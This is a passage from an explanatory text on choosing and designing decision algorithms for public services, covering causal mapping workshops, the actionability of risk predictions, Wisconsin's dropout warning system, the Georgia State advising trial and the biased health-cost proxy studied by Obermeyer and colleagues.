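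The modeller adds an arrow only when everyone in the room agrees to it. Disputed arrows go on a visible list called the parking lot, and evidence from outside the group can then help to settle them. In a project on child protection in England, participants suggested that staff were leaving because they had too much paperwork, and the researchers checked this against exit interviews. It also helps to record who proposed a disputed arrow, who doubts it and what evidence would change their minds. Some groups vote instead, but a vote can only decide which arrow to investigate first, not whether it is true.

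*Community based system dynamics* gives the people affected a larger role. Critics of Forrester's model of urban growth and decline objected that it reflected its builders' views and neglected those of city residents. In the community version, residents or service users help to choose the problem and learn to build and criticise models themselves. Martin and colleagues think it is especially important that these participants help to draw the first graph. For example, a bank might plot its profits, while borrowers might care more about their financial well-being than their credit scores. *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior* describes six workshops in Connecticut that included health care experts, first responders and people with lived experience. Martin and colleagues also warn that a precise map of a group's vulnerabilities could help someone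 exploit that group.

A map is useful to an algorithm's developers only if it can change the problem definition. After seeing the bursary loop, the college's principal might change the bursary rule, which needs no algorithm, so there may be no reason to build one. The college might also let advisers offer emergency grants, which would change the decision the algorithm serves, or follow students for eighteen months instead of twelve, which would change the algorithm's target.

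### Causal diagrams without loops

Researchers on algorithmic fairness often use another kind of diagram, the *directed acyclic graph*. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph can show the bursary loop only if each variable has a separate copy for each period, such as marks in October, bursary in November and shifts in December. But the graph helps an analyst decide which variables to take into account when estimating an effect from records.

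Suppose that half of 200 students choose to attend the adviser's meeting, and that students who are short of money attend less often and leave more often. The graph has arrows from money to attendance, money to leaving, and attendance to leaving.

| Students | Attended | Left after attending | Did not attend | Left without attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 80 | 10% | 20 | 15% |
| Short of money | 20 | 35% | 80 | 40% |
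| All | 100 | 15% | 100 | 35% |

The leaving rate is 20 percentage points lower among students who attended the meeting than among those who didn't. Money affects both attendance and leaving, so the analyst should compare students in similar financial circumstances, which reduces the difference to 5 points. If everyone attended, 22.5% would leave, compared with 27.5% if nobody did. These estimates are correct only if money is the only common cause that matters, which the analyst cannot prove from the records alone.

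A *structural causal model* also gives each variable an equation, including a term for unmeasured influences. With strong enough assumptions, an analyst can use it to estimate whether a particular student who left would have stayed if they had attended a meeting.

| Diagram | What it can express | What it lets one calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Feedback, the direction of effects, where delays occur | Nothing numerical |
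| Stock and flow diagram | Feedback, accumulation, the length of delays | How the system would develop over time, given a value for every rate |
| Directed acyclic graph | Which variables directly affect which, without loops | Which variables to adjust for, and then the average effect of an action if the data include them |
| Structural causal model | The same, with an equation for each variable | The effect of an action, and what would have happened to one person otherwise |

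Martin and colleagues complain that fairness researchers tend to use the last two to correct a model's inputs or outputs, rather than to question the problem it solves. They add that system dynamics has established ways of involving a group. But its simulations can run on guesses, so they can't replace estimating an effect from data. A sensible combination is to draw the feedback loops with a group first, then draw an acyclic graph for the one decision the algorithm will support.

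### Evidence from reviews and trials

People who take part in group model building usually report that it helped. *Application of group model building in implementation research* (Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 health studies. All 72 reported new insights, and 43 reported that participants reached a consensus. A result that every study reports is not very informative, though, and only 11 studies checked whether the workshops ran as intended. The work influenced a policy, programme or action plan in 23 studies, and the other 49 did not report whether it had.

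The results are less favorable when group model building is compared with other methods. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987 and found some evidence that the method improves communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitation does. But *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not, and its preliminary result was "no winners" on the quality of decisions or on how participants rated them.

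McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, tested the diagram separately from group discussion. Their task was a "hidden profile", in which each person holds only part of the information needed for a good decision. Some participants received notes of a meeting, some built a causal loop diagram, some received a finished diagram, and some received both the diagram and full information. Using a diagram had no effect on their understanding of the system, their confidence or the importance they gave to critical facts. According to *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference summary of the experiment, the participants were 93 business students who worked alone and imagined being in a group. The result is therefore evidence against the diagram as an aid to thinking alone, but it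 provides little evidence about whether a diagram helps people with different knowledge, such as a nurse and an accountant, discuss causes together.

The largest practical test is probably an Australian trial on childhood obesity, which Le, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies*. The researchers randomly assigned ten communities to start in 2015 or later. Community leaders mapped the local causes of obesity in three workshops, then planned and carried out their own activities. The trial found no clear effect on weight. The difference in children's standardised body mass index was −0.09 (95% interval −0.24 to 0.06) after two years and +0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) after four. Quality of life was better in the communities that started early, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale after two years and 3.0 points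 after four.

Another review, *Comprehensive application of a systems approach to obesity prevention*, notes that average body mass index in those communities fell during the first two years and then rose again. A study that stopped after two years might have looked more encouraging.

The workshops cost the government about A$76,000 per community, out of a total of A$383,000. The trial tested the whole programme, so it cannot isolate the effect of the maps. Communities also varied widely in how much they did afterwards. One carried out 86 activities in two years, while another, which faced natural disasters and staff changes, carried out nine.

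Group model building may not work as well when it is done with shortcuts. In an experiment, Gerrits (2017) found that shortcuts had a negative effect on most of the measured outcomes.

O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of how people learn from system dynamics models and found no field evidence that the models improve real decisions. All eight studies that measured decision quality took place in a laboratory. There is even less evidence about algorithms. Martin and colleagues proposed the method for machine learning products but illustrated it with an imaginary lender. A team can reasonably use a mapping workshop to find missing causes and disagreements, but it should not expect the workshop by itself to produce a better algorithm.

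### Large maps and false arrows

Almost everything affects dropout in some way, so a map can grow until nobody can read it. Practitioners therefore recommend mapping a problem rather than a whole system. Rouwette and Franco advise leaving out any variable that would not change the behaviour in the original graph. This rule is good but hard to apply without a simulation, and most of the health projects that Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues reviewed never built one.

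A more serious objection is that a group can agree on something false. O'Neill and colleagues warn that apparent consensus may be only conformity or compromise. Rouwette and Franco distinguish between a map of what a group believes and a map of the world itself. The first can help colleagues understand each other even if it is inaccurate. An algorithm needs the second, because students will leave for their actual reasons, whatever the staff have agreed. Inviting people with different experience makes a shared mistake less likely, but it doesn't test whether the arrows on the map are right. Somebody still had to check the Dutch judge's forecast about longer sentences against the sentencing records.

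Modellers can test a map by simulating it and comparing the result with past data. If the simulation cannot reproduce the original graph, something in the map is wrong. The map may still be wrong if the simulation matches, because different causes can produce the same curve. A bursary loop could explain five years of rising dropout, but so could rising rents.

Testing every arrow would take too long, so it makes sense to start with those where the result could change the problem definition. If the choice between more advisers and a new bursary rule depends on whether night shifts cause absences, the college could ask a random sample of 50 students about their working hours before anyone builds a model.

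## Deciding whether a prediction can guide the action

Even if the college confirms that night shifts cause absences, it has to decide what information its algorithm should give the advisers. A common choice is a risk score, an estimate of each student's chance of leaving. People who choose one usually assume that staff will know what to do once they know which students will do badly.

Using a risk prediction to choose the action is reasonable when one cause accounts for nearly all the bad outcomes and one remedy fixes it. If every student who dropped out did so because of an unpaid bill, a list of students likely to drop out would also be a list of students who need money. When there are several causes, two students can have the same 60% risk for different reasons. One may need a grant and the other a maths tutor, and an adviser can't tell from the score which student needs which.

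### Two causes and one repair

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used a small model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* to work out what a prediction is worth to someone who has to act. A good outcome requires two conditions, which for a student might be enough money and enough preparation. Each is missing with probability 0.25, independently of the other. The college can learn one fact about each student and then repair at most one condition. A repair always works and costs c, where one good outcome is worth 1.

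Of 160 students, 90 have both money and preparation (0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%), 30 lack only money, 30 lack only preparation, and 10 lack both. If the college does nothing, 70 leave.

Suppose the college can learn one of three facts about a student. The first is whether the student will leave, which predicts the outcome with 100% accuracy. The second is whether the student has enough money. The best prediction from this fact is that students with enough money stay and the others leave. It is wrong only for the 30 who have money but lack preparation, so it is 81.25% accurate. The third is whether the student lacks only preparation. Predicting that those 30 students leave and everyone else stays is wrong for the 40 who lack money, so it is 75% accurate.

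The order reverses when the college uses these facts to choose repairs.

| What the college knows | Repairs | Students rescued | Value per student, c = 0.3 | Value per student, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | 70 | 30 | (30 − 21) / 160 = 0.056 | 0 (repairs would cost 35) |
| Who lacks money | 40 | 30 | (30 − 12) / 160 = 0.113 | (30 − 20) / 160 = 0.063 |
| Who lacks only preparation | 30 | 30 | (30 − 9) / 160 = 0.131 | (30 − 15) / 160 = 0.094 |

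With a perfect prediction, the college knows which 70 students will leave but not what they lack. If it gives all of them money, 30 stay and the other 40 leave anyway because they are unprepared. At a cost of 0.5, the wasted grants outweigh the benefit, so the college does better by ignoring the prediction and doing nothing.

In general, if p is the chance that a condition is missing and q = 1 − p, the three values are

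V(outcome) = max(0, pq − (1 − q²)c)

V(one cause) = max(0, pq − pc) + max(0, pq − qc)

V(only the second missing) = pq(1 − c) + max(0, pq − (1 − pq)c)

The term pq is the share of students whom a given repair would rescue, here 18.75%. The last term in the second and third formulas is the value of making the other repair for everyone else, which is worthwhile only when the cost of a repair is low. At a cost of 0.1, for example, knowing the outcome is worth 0.144 per student, and knowing each of the other facts 0.275.

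Liu and colleagues prove a general version for any yes-or-no outcome that depends on any number of yes-or-no conditions. If acting costs less than a good outcome is worth, and no single action would produce a good outcome for everybody, then some other yes-or-no fact is more useful for choosing actions than perfect knowledge of the outcome. In the proof, that fact is whether the best action for people heading for a bad outcome would rescue a given person. A planner who knows this rescues the same people as one who knows the outcome, without paying for the action where it would not help.

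The exception is when a single action would work in every case. If a grant solved every leaver's problem, no other fact would be more useful than knowing who will leave, whatever the grant cost. A second theorem gives a similar result for a prediction combined with other facts.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The better fact in the proof amounts to "this action would rescue this person", which is what advisers wish they knew. The theorem shows that such a fact exists, but not that anyone can measure it. Liu and colleagues offer some approximations. A student with a Pell grant, a US federal award, has exceptional financial need and is in good academic standing, so the student's problem is probably a lack of money. In medicine, a cough could be a cold or COVID, while losing taste and smell points more clearly to COVID.

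The model favors prediction in one respect, by assuming that it is perfect, which no real prediction is. But it also favors diagnosis, by assuming that the college can measure a cause without error. If a test for lack of money gave the wrong answer for one student in six, its value at a cost of 0.3 would fall to 0.056, the same as that of a perfect prediction. The model also assumes that the planner knows exactly how the conditions produce the outcome and that repairs never fail. In real colleges, students who are short of money may also be more likely to be badly prepared. That would increase the number who lack both money and preparation, and one repair cannot help them.

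The limit of one fact per student probably matters most. If advisers interviewed all 160 students and learned both facts, they could rescue 60 at a cost of 18, for a value of 0.263 per student. With a perfect prediction, they could find the same 60 by interviewing only the 70 students who were going to leave. A prediction can therefore help advisers decide whom to diagnose, even if it is a poor guide to the remedy. The theorems do not cover this case because the planner in the model chooses the same measurements for everyone in advance.

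### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. Every year the system used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first, but schools varied in what they did for those students. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, which describes how the department built DEWS, emphasises how accurate the predictions were.

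*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that DEWS ranked students well. Of about 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. Given one student who graduated and one who didn't, DEWS ranked them correctly about 80% of the time.

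The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, to test whether the labels helped students. DEWS added a margin of about 0.03 to a student's predicted chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. Students with results of 0.784 and 0.786 are practically the same apart from their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label.

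Among 1,888 students close to this cut-off, being labeled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for being labeled moderate-risk rather than low-risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1), based on 2,746 students. Both analyses covered only districts whose staff logged on at least once a year.

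The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported, based on an early version of this research, that DEWS had "no effect" on graduation for high-risk students. That claim is too strong, since the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. The study also only compares the effects of two labels on students whose predicted chance of graduating was about 75%, so it can't show what would have happened without DEWS or how labeling affected students at much higher risk.

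Educators told The Markup that they had received little training in how the system generated its predictions, and students called the high-risk label stigmatising and discouraging. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, DEWS gave White students a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that worked down the DEWS ranking would have reached the White students first, even though both groups were equally likely to graduate.

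Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether individual scores were necessary. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% the school-level model rated most at risk. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, helping the students on either list would produce the same number of extra graduates.

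This result depends on the equal effect, which the researchers assumed but did not measure. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in good schools, but it allows for remedies that can't be identified from individual scores, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and finding those five does not require machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a shortage of interventions that reliably change students' lives.

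### The advising trial at Georgia State

The usual counterexample is a trial led by Georgia State University. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports that 11 US universities randomly assigned more than 10,000 students to usual advising, either alone or with a dedicated adviser added. All the students were from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Most of the dedicated advisers started with 150 students or fewer. They drew up degree plans and, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*, received real-time alerts when a student went off track.

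At Georgia State, 68% of the students with a dedicated adviser graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the control group. Across all 11 universities, the rate was 70% in both groups. Later papers often mention only the Georgia State result, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) do in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

Georgia State's result, with a p-value of 0.018, could have been luck. If the advising had no effect anywhere, the chance of a p-value that low at one or more of 11 universities would be about 18%. But there were reasons to expect more from Georgia State in advance. It kept the programme going for six years, while the others stopped after three. It already had centralised advising, so the new adviser was a student's only adviser. At eight other universities, students also kept a departmental adviser, whom they often preferred. Some universities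 had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to search the data for warnings themselves. Ithaka S+R judged Georgia State's alert tools and support systems to be better than those elsewhere, although Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often.

| | Wisconsin | Georgia State |
|---|---|---|
| What staff received | A yearly risk label | Alerts during the term and a degree plan |
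| Who acted | Left to each school | One adviser responsible for the student |
| What the study compared | High-risk and moderate-risk labels near the cut-off | A dedicated adviser and usual advising |
| Effect on graduation | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) | +7 points (roughly 1 to 13) |

The intervals overlap too much for these figures to show that Georgia State's approach worked better than Wisconsin's. The Georgia State trial also did not isolate the algorithm's effect, because the control group received data-based advising too, though it was less intensive. The seven points are the effect of the whole package, and one-to-one guidance may account for much of it. Arnold Ventures' *Positive impacts on bachelor's degree receipt in a randomized controlled trial* summarises another trial, in which a programme called Bottom Line gave low-income students an adviser from their last year of high school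 through up to six years of college. The programme raised the share who earned a degree by about eight points.

Georgia State does have a program that closely fits the two-cause model. It monitors students' accounts and automatically pays up to $2,500 of an unpaid balance so that they can stay enrolled. The balance shows which obstacle a student faces, and the grant removes it. Ithaka S+R concluded from a separate evaluation that these grants shortened students' time to a degree.

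### When prediction is what is missing

Some decisions depend mainly on a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

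If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome, the value of doing slightly more of X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which may depend on the outcome. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so calculating this term requires a prediction. The second term is the effect of the action on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains, but it is the only possible benefit of the rain dance.

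Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world example is hip and knee replacement. Patients go through a painful recovery before they benefit, so someone who dies within the year has the pain and little of the benefit. They used records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They calculated that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

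Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this calculation assumes patients with the same risk of death benefit equally from surgery. Patients recover at different speeds, and some would accept a high risk for a few months of easier walking. Wang and colleagues also point out that almost four survivors would have to wait for each futile operation avoided, which they describe as getting about 80% of the decisions wrong. That description seems unfair, because someone else would have surgery in place of each patient who waits. They concede that their objection is weaker if the algorithm reallocates only the riskiest 1% of operations.

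Their paper criticises *predictive optimization*, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. The first of their seven objections is the gap between predicting and intervening. Others include poor proxies, limited accuracy and the difficulty of contesting a decision.

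The first objection is partly that a prediction can narrow the actions that policymakers consider. Courts that predict which defendants will miss a hearing tend to think about whom to detain, even though reminding defendants of the date reduces missed hearings. In the umbrella example, the policymaker might have overlooked the option of staying indoors.

Wang and colleagues report finding no problem where one can identify the best intervention without a causal model. Their eight cases cannot establish that no such problem exists, because they chose the cases for being consequential, widespread and well documented. They also softened their conclusion, from calling predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft to arguing in the 2024 version that it fails on its own terms.

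In *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues accept that a prediction may be enough to guide some hospital discharges, because sending a patient home typically doesn't change the course of the disease. But they want developers to state that assumption so that somebody can check it. It might well be wrong for a patient who needs monitoring at home. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that a model can help to bring about the outcomes it predicts, so a similar check matters when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis.

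Jon Kleinberg co-wrote both the umbrella paper and the two-cause model, and the two are compatible. An umbrella is useful to anyone caught in the rain, much like the single decisive action in the theorem. The disagreement is about how many public decisions resemble umbrellas. Inviting a student to a meeting is different from using an umbrella because the invitation is meant to change whether the student leaves school.

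### Ranking people by risk or by benefit

An alternative to ranking students by risk is to rank them by how much the meeting would help:

benefit = P(leaves without a meeting) − P(leaves with a meeting)

A risk score estimates at most the first probability. Whether that is enough depends on how the benefit varies with risk. Suppose a college can offer 150 meetings and has three groups of 150 students each.

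| Group | Risk without a meeting | Benefit if meetings prevent a quarter of departures | Benefit if meetings mainly help with one course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working nights and far behind | 80% | 20 points | 4 points |
| Behind in one course | 40% | 10 points | 16 points |
| On track | 8% | 2 points | 1 point |

In the first scenario the meeting cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, so the students at highest risk also benefit most. Inviting them prevents 30 departures, and no other choice of group does better. In the second scenario inviting them prevents only six, while inviting the middle group prevents 24. A risk ranking can therefore be a good way to choose whom to invite, but someone has to find out which scenario is closer to the truth.

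Researchers have recently tried to combine the two approaches. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) compares two ways to estimate who benefits from a treatment. Risk modelling predicts each person's outcome without treatment and lets the benefit vary with that risk. Treatment effect modelling lets the benefit depend directly on age, income and other characteristics. Treatment effect modelling can distinguish between two people who have the same risk but would respond differently, but it usually needs more data because it estimates more quantities.

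A simpler question is whether an action helps high-risk people on average. *Estimating Group Average Treatment Effects in High-Risk Populations with Unobserved Target Membership* (2026) shows how to answer it even when the study's records don't identify who is at high risk. The method uses other data to estimate each participant's probability of being at high risk, then gives more weight to those with a higher probability. A college could use such an estimate to check its risk ranking before relying on it.

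Researchers can also easily estimate the effect of something that isn't an action. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (Paz, 2026) used the records of 16,868 engineering students in Argentina to estimate that passing at most one subject by the end of the second term raised the chance of dropping out within three years by 25.3 percentage points. Repeating an important algebra course for the first time raised it by an estimated 12.7 points. These results suggest that help should come early, but a college can't decide that a student will pass two subjects. It can offer tutoring or a lighter timetable, which may have a much smaller effect. The estimates may also be wrong if the records omit something that affects both early results and dropout, such as a student's working hours.

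Measuring benefit takes many people. A college might invite 150 students at random and compare them with 150 others. If about 20% of the students left, the college would know the effect only to within about nine percentage points either way. Distinguishing the effects for separate groups would take far more students, so a single college would need to combine several years of data or work with other colleges. Staff also have to use the result. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which some caseworkers received software that recommended the most effective programme for each jobseeker but largely ignored it.

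A public service may legitimately choose to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more from the same hour of advice. It should state this purpose openly and still check that the help does some good.

### A procedure for choosing

The following questions are in order of how cheaply a team can answer them.

1. **Does anyone need to be selected?** List the possible actions, including those for everyone or for a whole school. If the service can afford to help everyone eligible, or a simple rule finds nearly the same people, it needs no algorithm.
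2. **Would the action change the outcome being predicted?** If it would not, and people with the same prediction would gain about equally from it, use *prediction*.
3. **Does one action help nearly everyone at risk?** If so, a *prediction* can again be enough. Evidence for this should come from a trial or a close substitute such as Wisconsin's cut-off comparison.
4. **Do different causes call for different actions, and can staff observe the causes?** Use *diagnosis*, such as an account check, a short test or an interview. If diagnosis is expensive, a prediction can decide who gets it first, but the team should check how many people with fixable problems the prediction misses.
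5. **Is it unclear who benefits from the action?** Use *effect estimation*, preferably with a randomised trial, and check beforehand that there are enough people for a useful answer. Kern and colleagues consider causal reasoning mandatory where decisions affect health, safety or legal outcomes, and treat causal assumptions that nobody can verify as a warning against using the system.
6. **Do none of these work?** Use *no algorithm*. The service can set priorities by published categories, as the US did for the first COVID-19 vaccines, or hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues suggest both.

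The college already records unpaid fees and failed tests, so staff could offer grants for the first and tutoring for the second without a risk score. The 150 meetings could then go to students whose attendance has fallen for no known reason, so that advisers can ask them what is wrong. If more than 150 students qualify, a lottery would give each of them an equal chance, and the college could fairly judge whether the meetings help by comparing students who got one with those who missed out.

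## Choosing what the model should predict

A team that decides to use a prediction still has to choose what to predict. A team that estimates the effect of an action must likewise choose which recorded outcome the action should improve. The target is usually a proxy for a construct, such as a patient's need for care. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy.

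### Why test data cannot expose a bad proxy

As with the college's register, test records carry the same proxy labels as the training records. Let H be the construct, Y the recorded proxy and Ŷ the model's prediction of Y. The error that matters is the distance between the prediction and the construct, and it has two parts:

Ŷ − H = (Ŷ − Y) + (Y − H)

The test records contain Y but not H, so developers can calculate only the first bracket. Suppose a patient needs care that would cost $9,000 a year but can't get time off work for appointments, so the records show spending of $5,000. A model that predicts $5,200 seems to be wrong by $200, but it underestimates the patient's need by $3,800. A model that predicts exactly $5,000 would match the records better and underestimate need by $4,000.

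Gaps between a proxy and the construct it stands for often follow a pattern, whereas random gaps would largely cancel out in comparisons between groups. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct a comparison between men's and women's heights.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

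The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Many health systems there run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes aim to prevent medical crises, which helps patients and saves the cost of emergency treatment. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

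The developers of these tools assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and that a patient's future health costs show how great those needs are. Cost is a tempting choice because it summarises health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning, as Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher and emergency doctor, explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The whole industry used it. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

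Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the ten in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its scores, its inputs and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

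The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally when it forecast spending. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was in the second bracket of the equation. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, jobs, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reason, an accurate prediction of these costs will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

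The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
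| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last, but in the three middle columns no model is more than 4.4 percentage points ahead of another. A developer who looked only at performance might have considered the targets interchangeable.

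The study is better known for a larger figure, from a simulation in which the Black share of automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when choosing them, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

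### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the data and the training method but replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The new target cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses.

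In public, the company, Optum, was less receptive. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes it as calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to use the cost model alongside other information, especially the doctor's expertise. This is reasonable in principle, but the study had tested it. Of the patients the hospital actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors' judgement therefore corrected little of the bias, although administrative rules also limited whom they could enrol.

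New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. In February 2024, in written testimony to the US Senate titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer said, without giving numbers, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers still described cost predictions as "health risks" or "health needs". He also pointed out that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need.

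The new target was an improvement, but it is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of recorded illnesses probably understates how sick the patient is, as cost does, though less severely. The new target also keeps the developers' other assumption, that the sickest patients are the ones a nurse can help most, which is not necessarily true.

Predicting the benefit directly can still leave this difficulty. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, for reasons that include income and where they live. The model's predictions may therefore reflect those social conditions instead of how well screening works.

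### Who could have caught it

Health services researchers, who study which patients get care and why, were the people most likely to question the cost assumption. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, specialists had known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The developers could have learned this by talking to one of them.

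*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access would affect a cost-based proxy, compliance staff may not have known how to check an algorithm for this effect, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. These explanations are guesses, since nobody interviewed the people involved, but the one about clinicians fits the enrolment figures. A doctor sees one patient and one score at a time, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of patients with equal scores. The paper also cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer replicated the findings nationally, which answers the concern about relying on one centre.

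A causal map would have been missing a single arrow, showing that access to care affects spending. A nurse or social worker in a poor district could probably have identified that link.

Some teams now use written questions to catch such errors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This is the right question, but a group of actuaries and programmers could have answered "yes" in good faith and missed the error.

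### How data scientists choose a target

Few developers describe how they choose a target, so the interviews in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) are useful. Fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, each described a past project and then worked through an imaginary one. They mostly started with data that somebody else had collected for another reason, tried a target, looked at the results and tried again. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is at hand. The textbook method of measurement is to define a construct first and then collect data on it.

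The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing a target. *Validity* was whether the target captured what they cared about, and *predictive performance* was whether a model could predict it. *Simplicity* mattered because colleagues had to understand and maintain the result. One interviewee measured students' "engagement" by combining several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted the measure when it showed that their new features had not helped. *Portability* was whether the target would work elsewhere, so one veterinary team used fairly coarse health information that different clinics could supply. The last criterion was *resources*. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company did not want to give pupils extra tests, even to get better data, because tests take time away from lessons.

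When a target failed on one of these criteria, the interviewees had five ways to change it.

*Piggybacking* means copying a choice from an earlier project. A team that built essay-marking software adopted the most common measure of success in its field, and its model almost never gave a top mark. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The team then switched to a measure that left some chance of a top mark.

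*Composing* means combining several outcomes into one target. One data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, and defined it as the difference between their school grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Students with low values were later more willing to copy homework and more likely to drop out, which is some evidence for the measure. But a student who works nights or cares for a sick parent could also have lower grades than predicted, and would be wrongly rated as having a poor work ethic.

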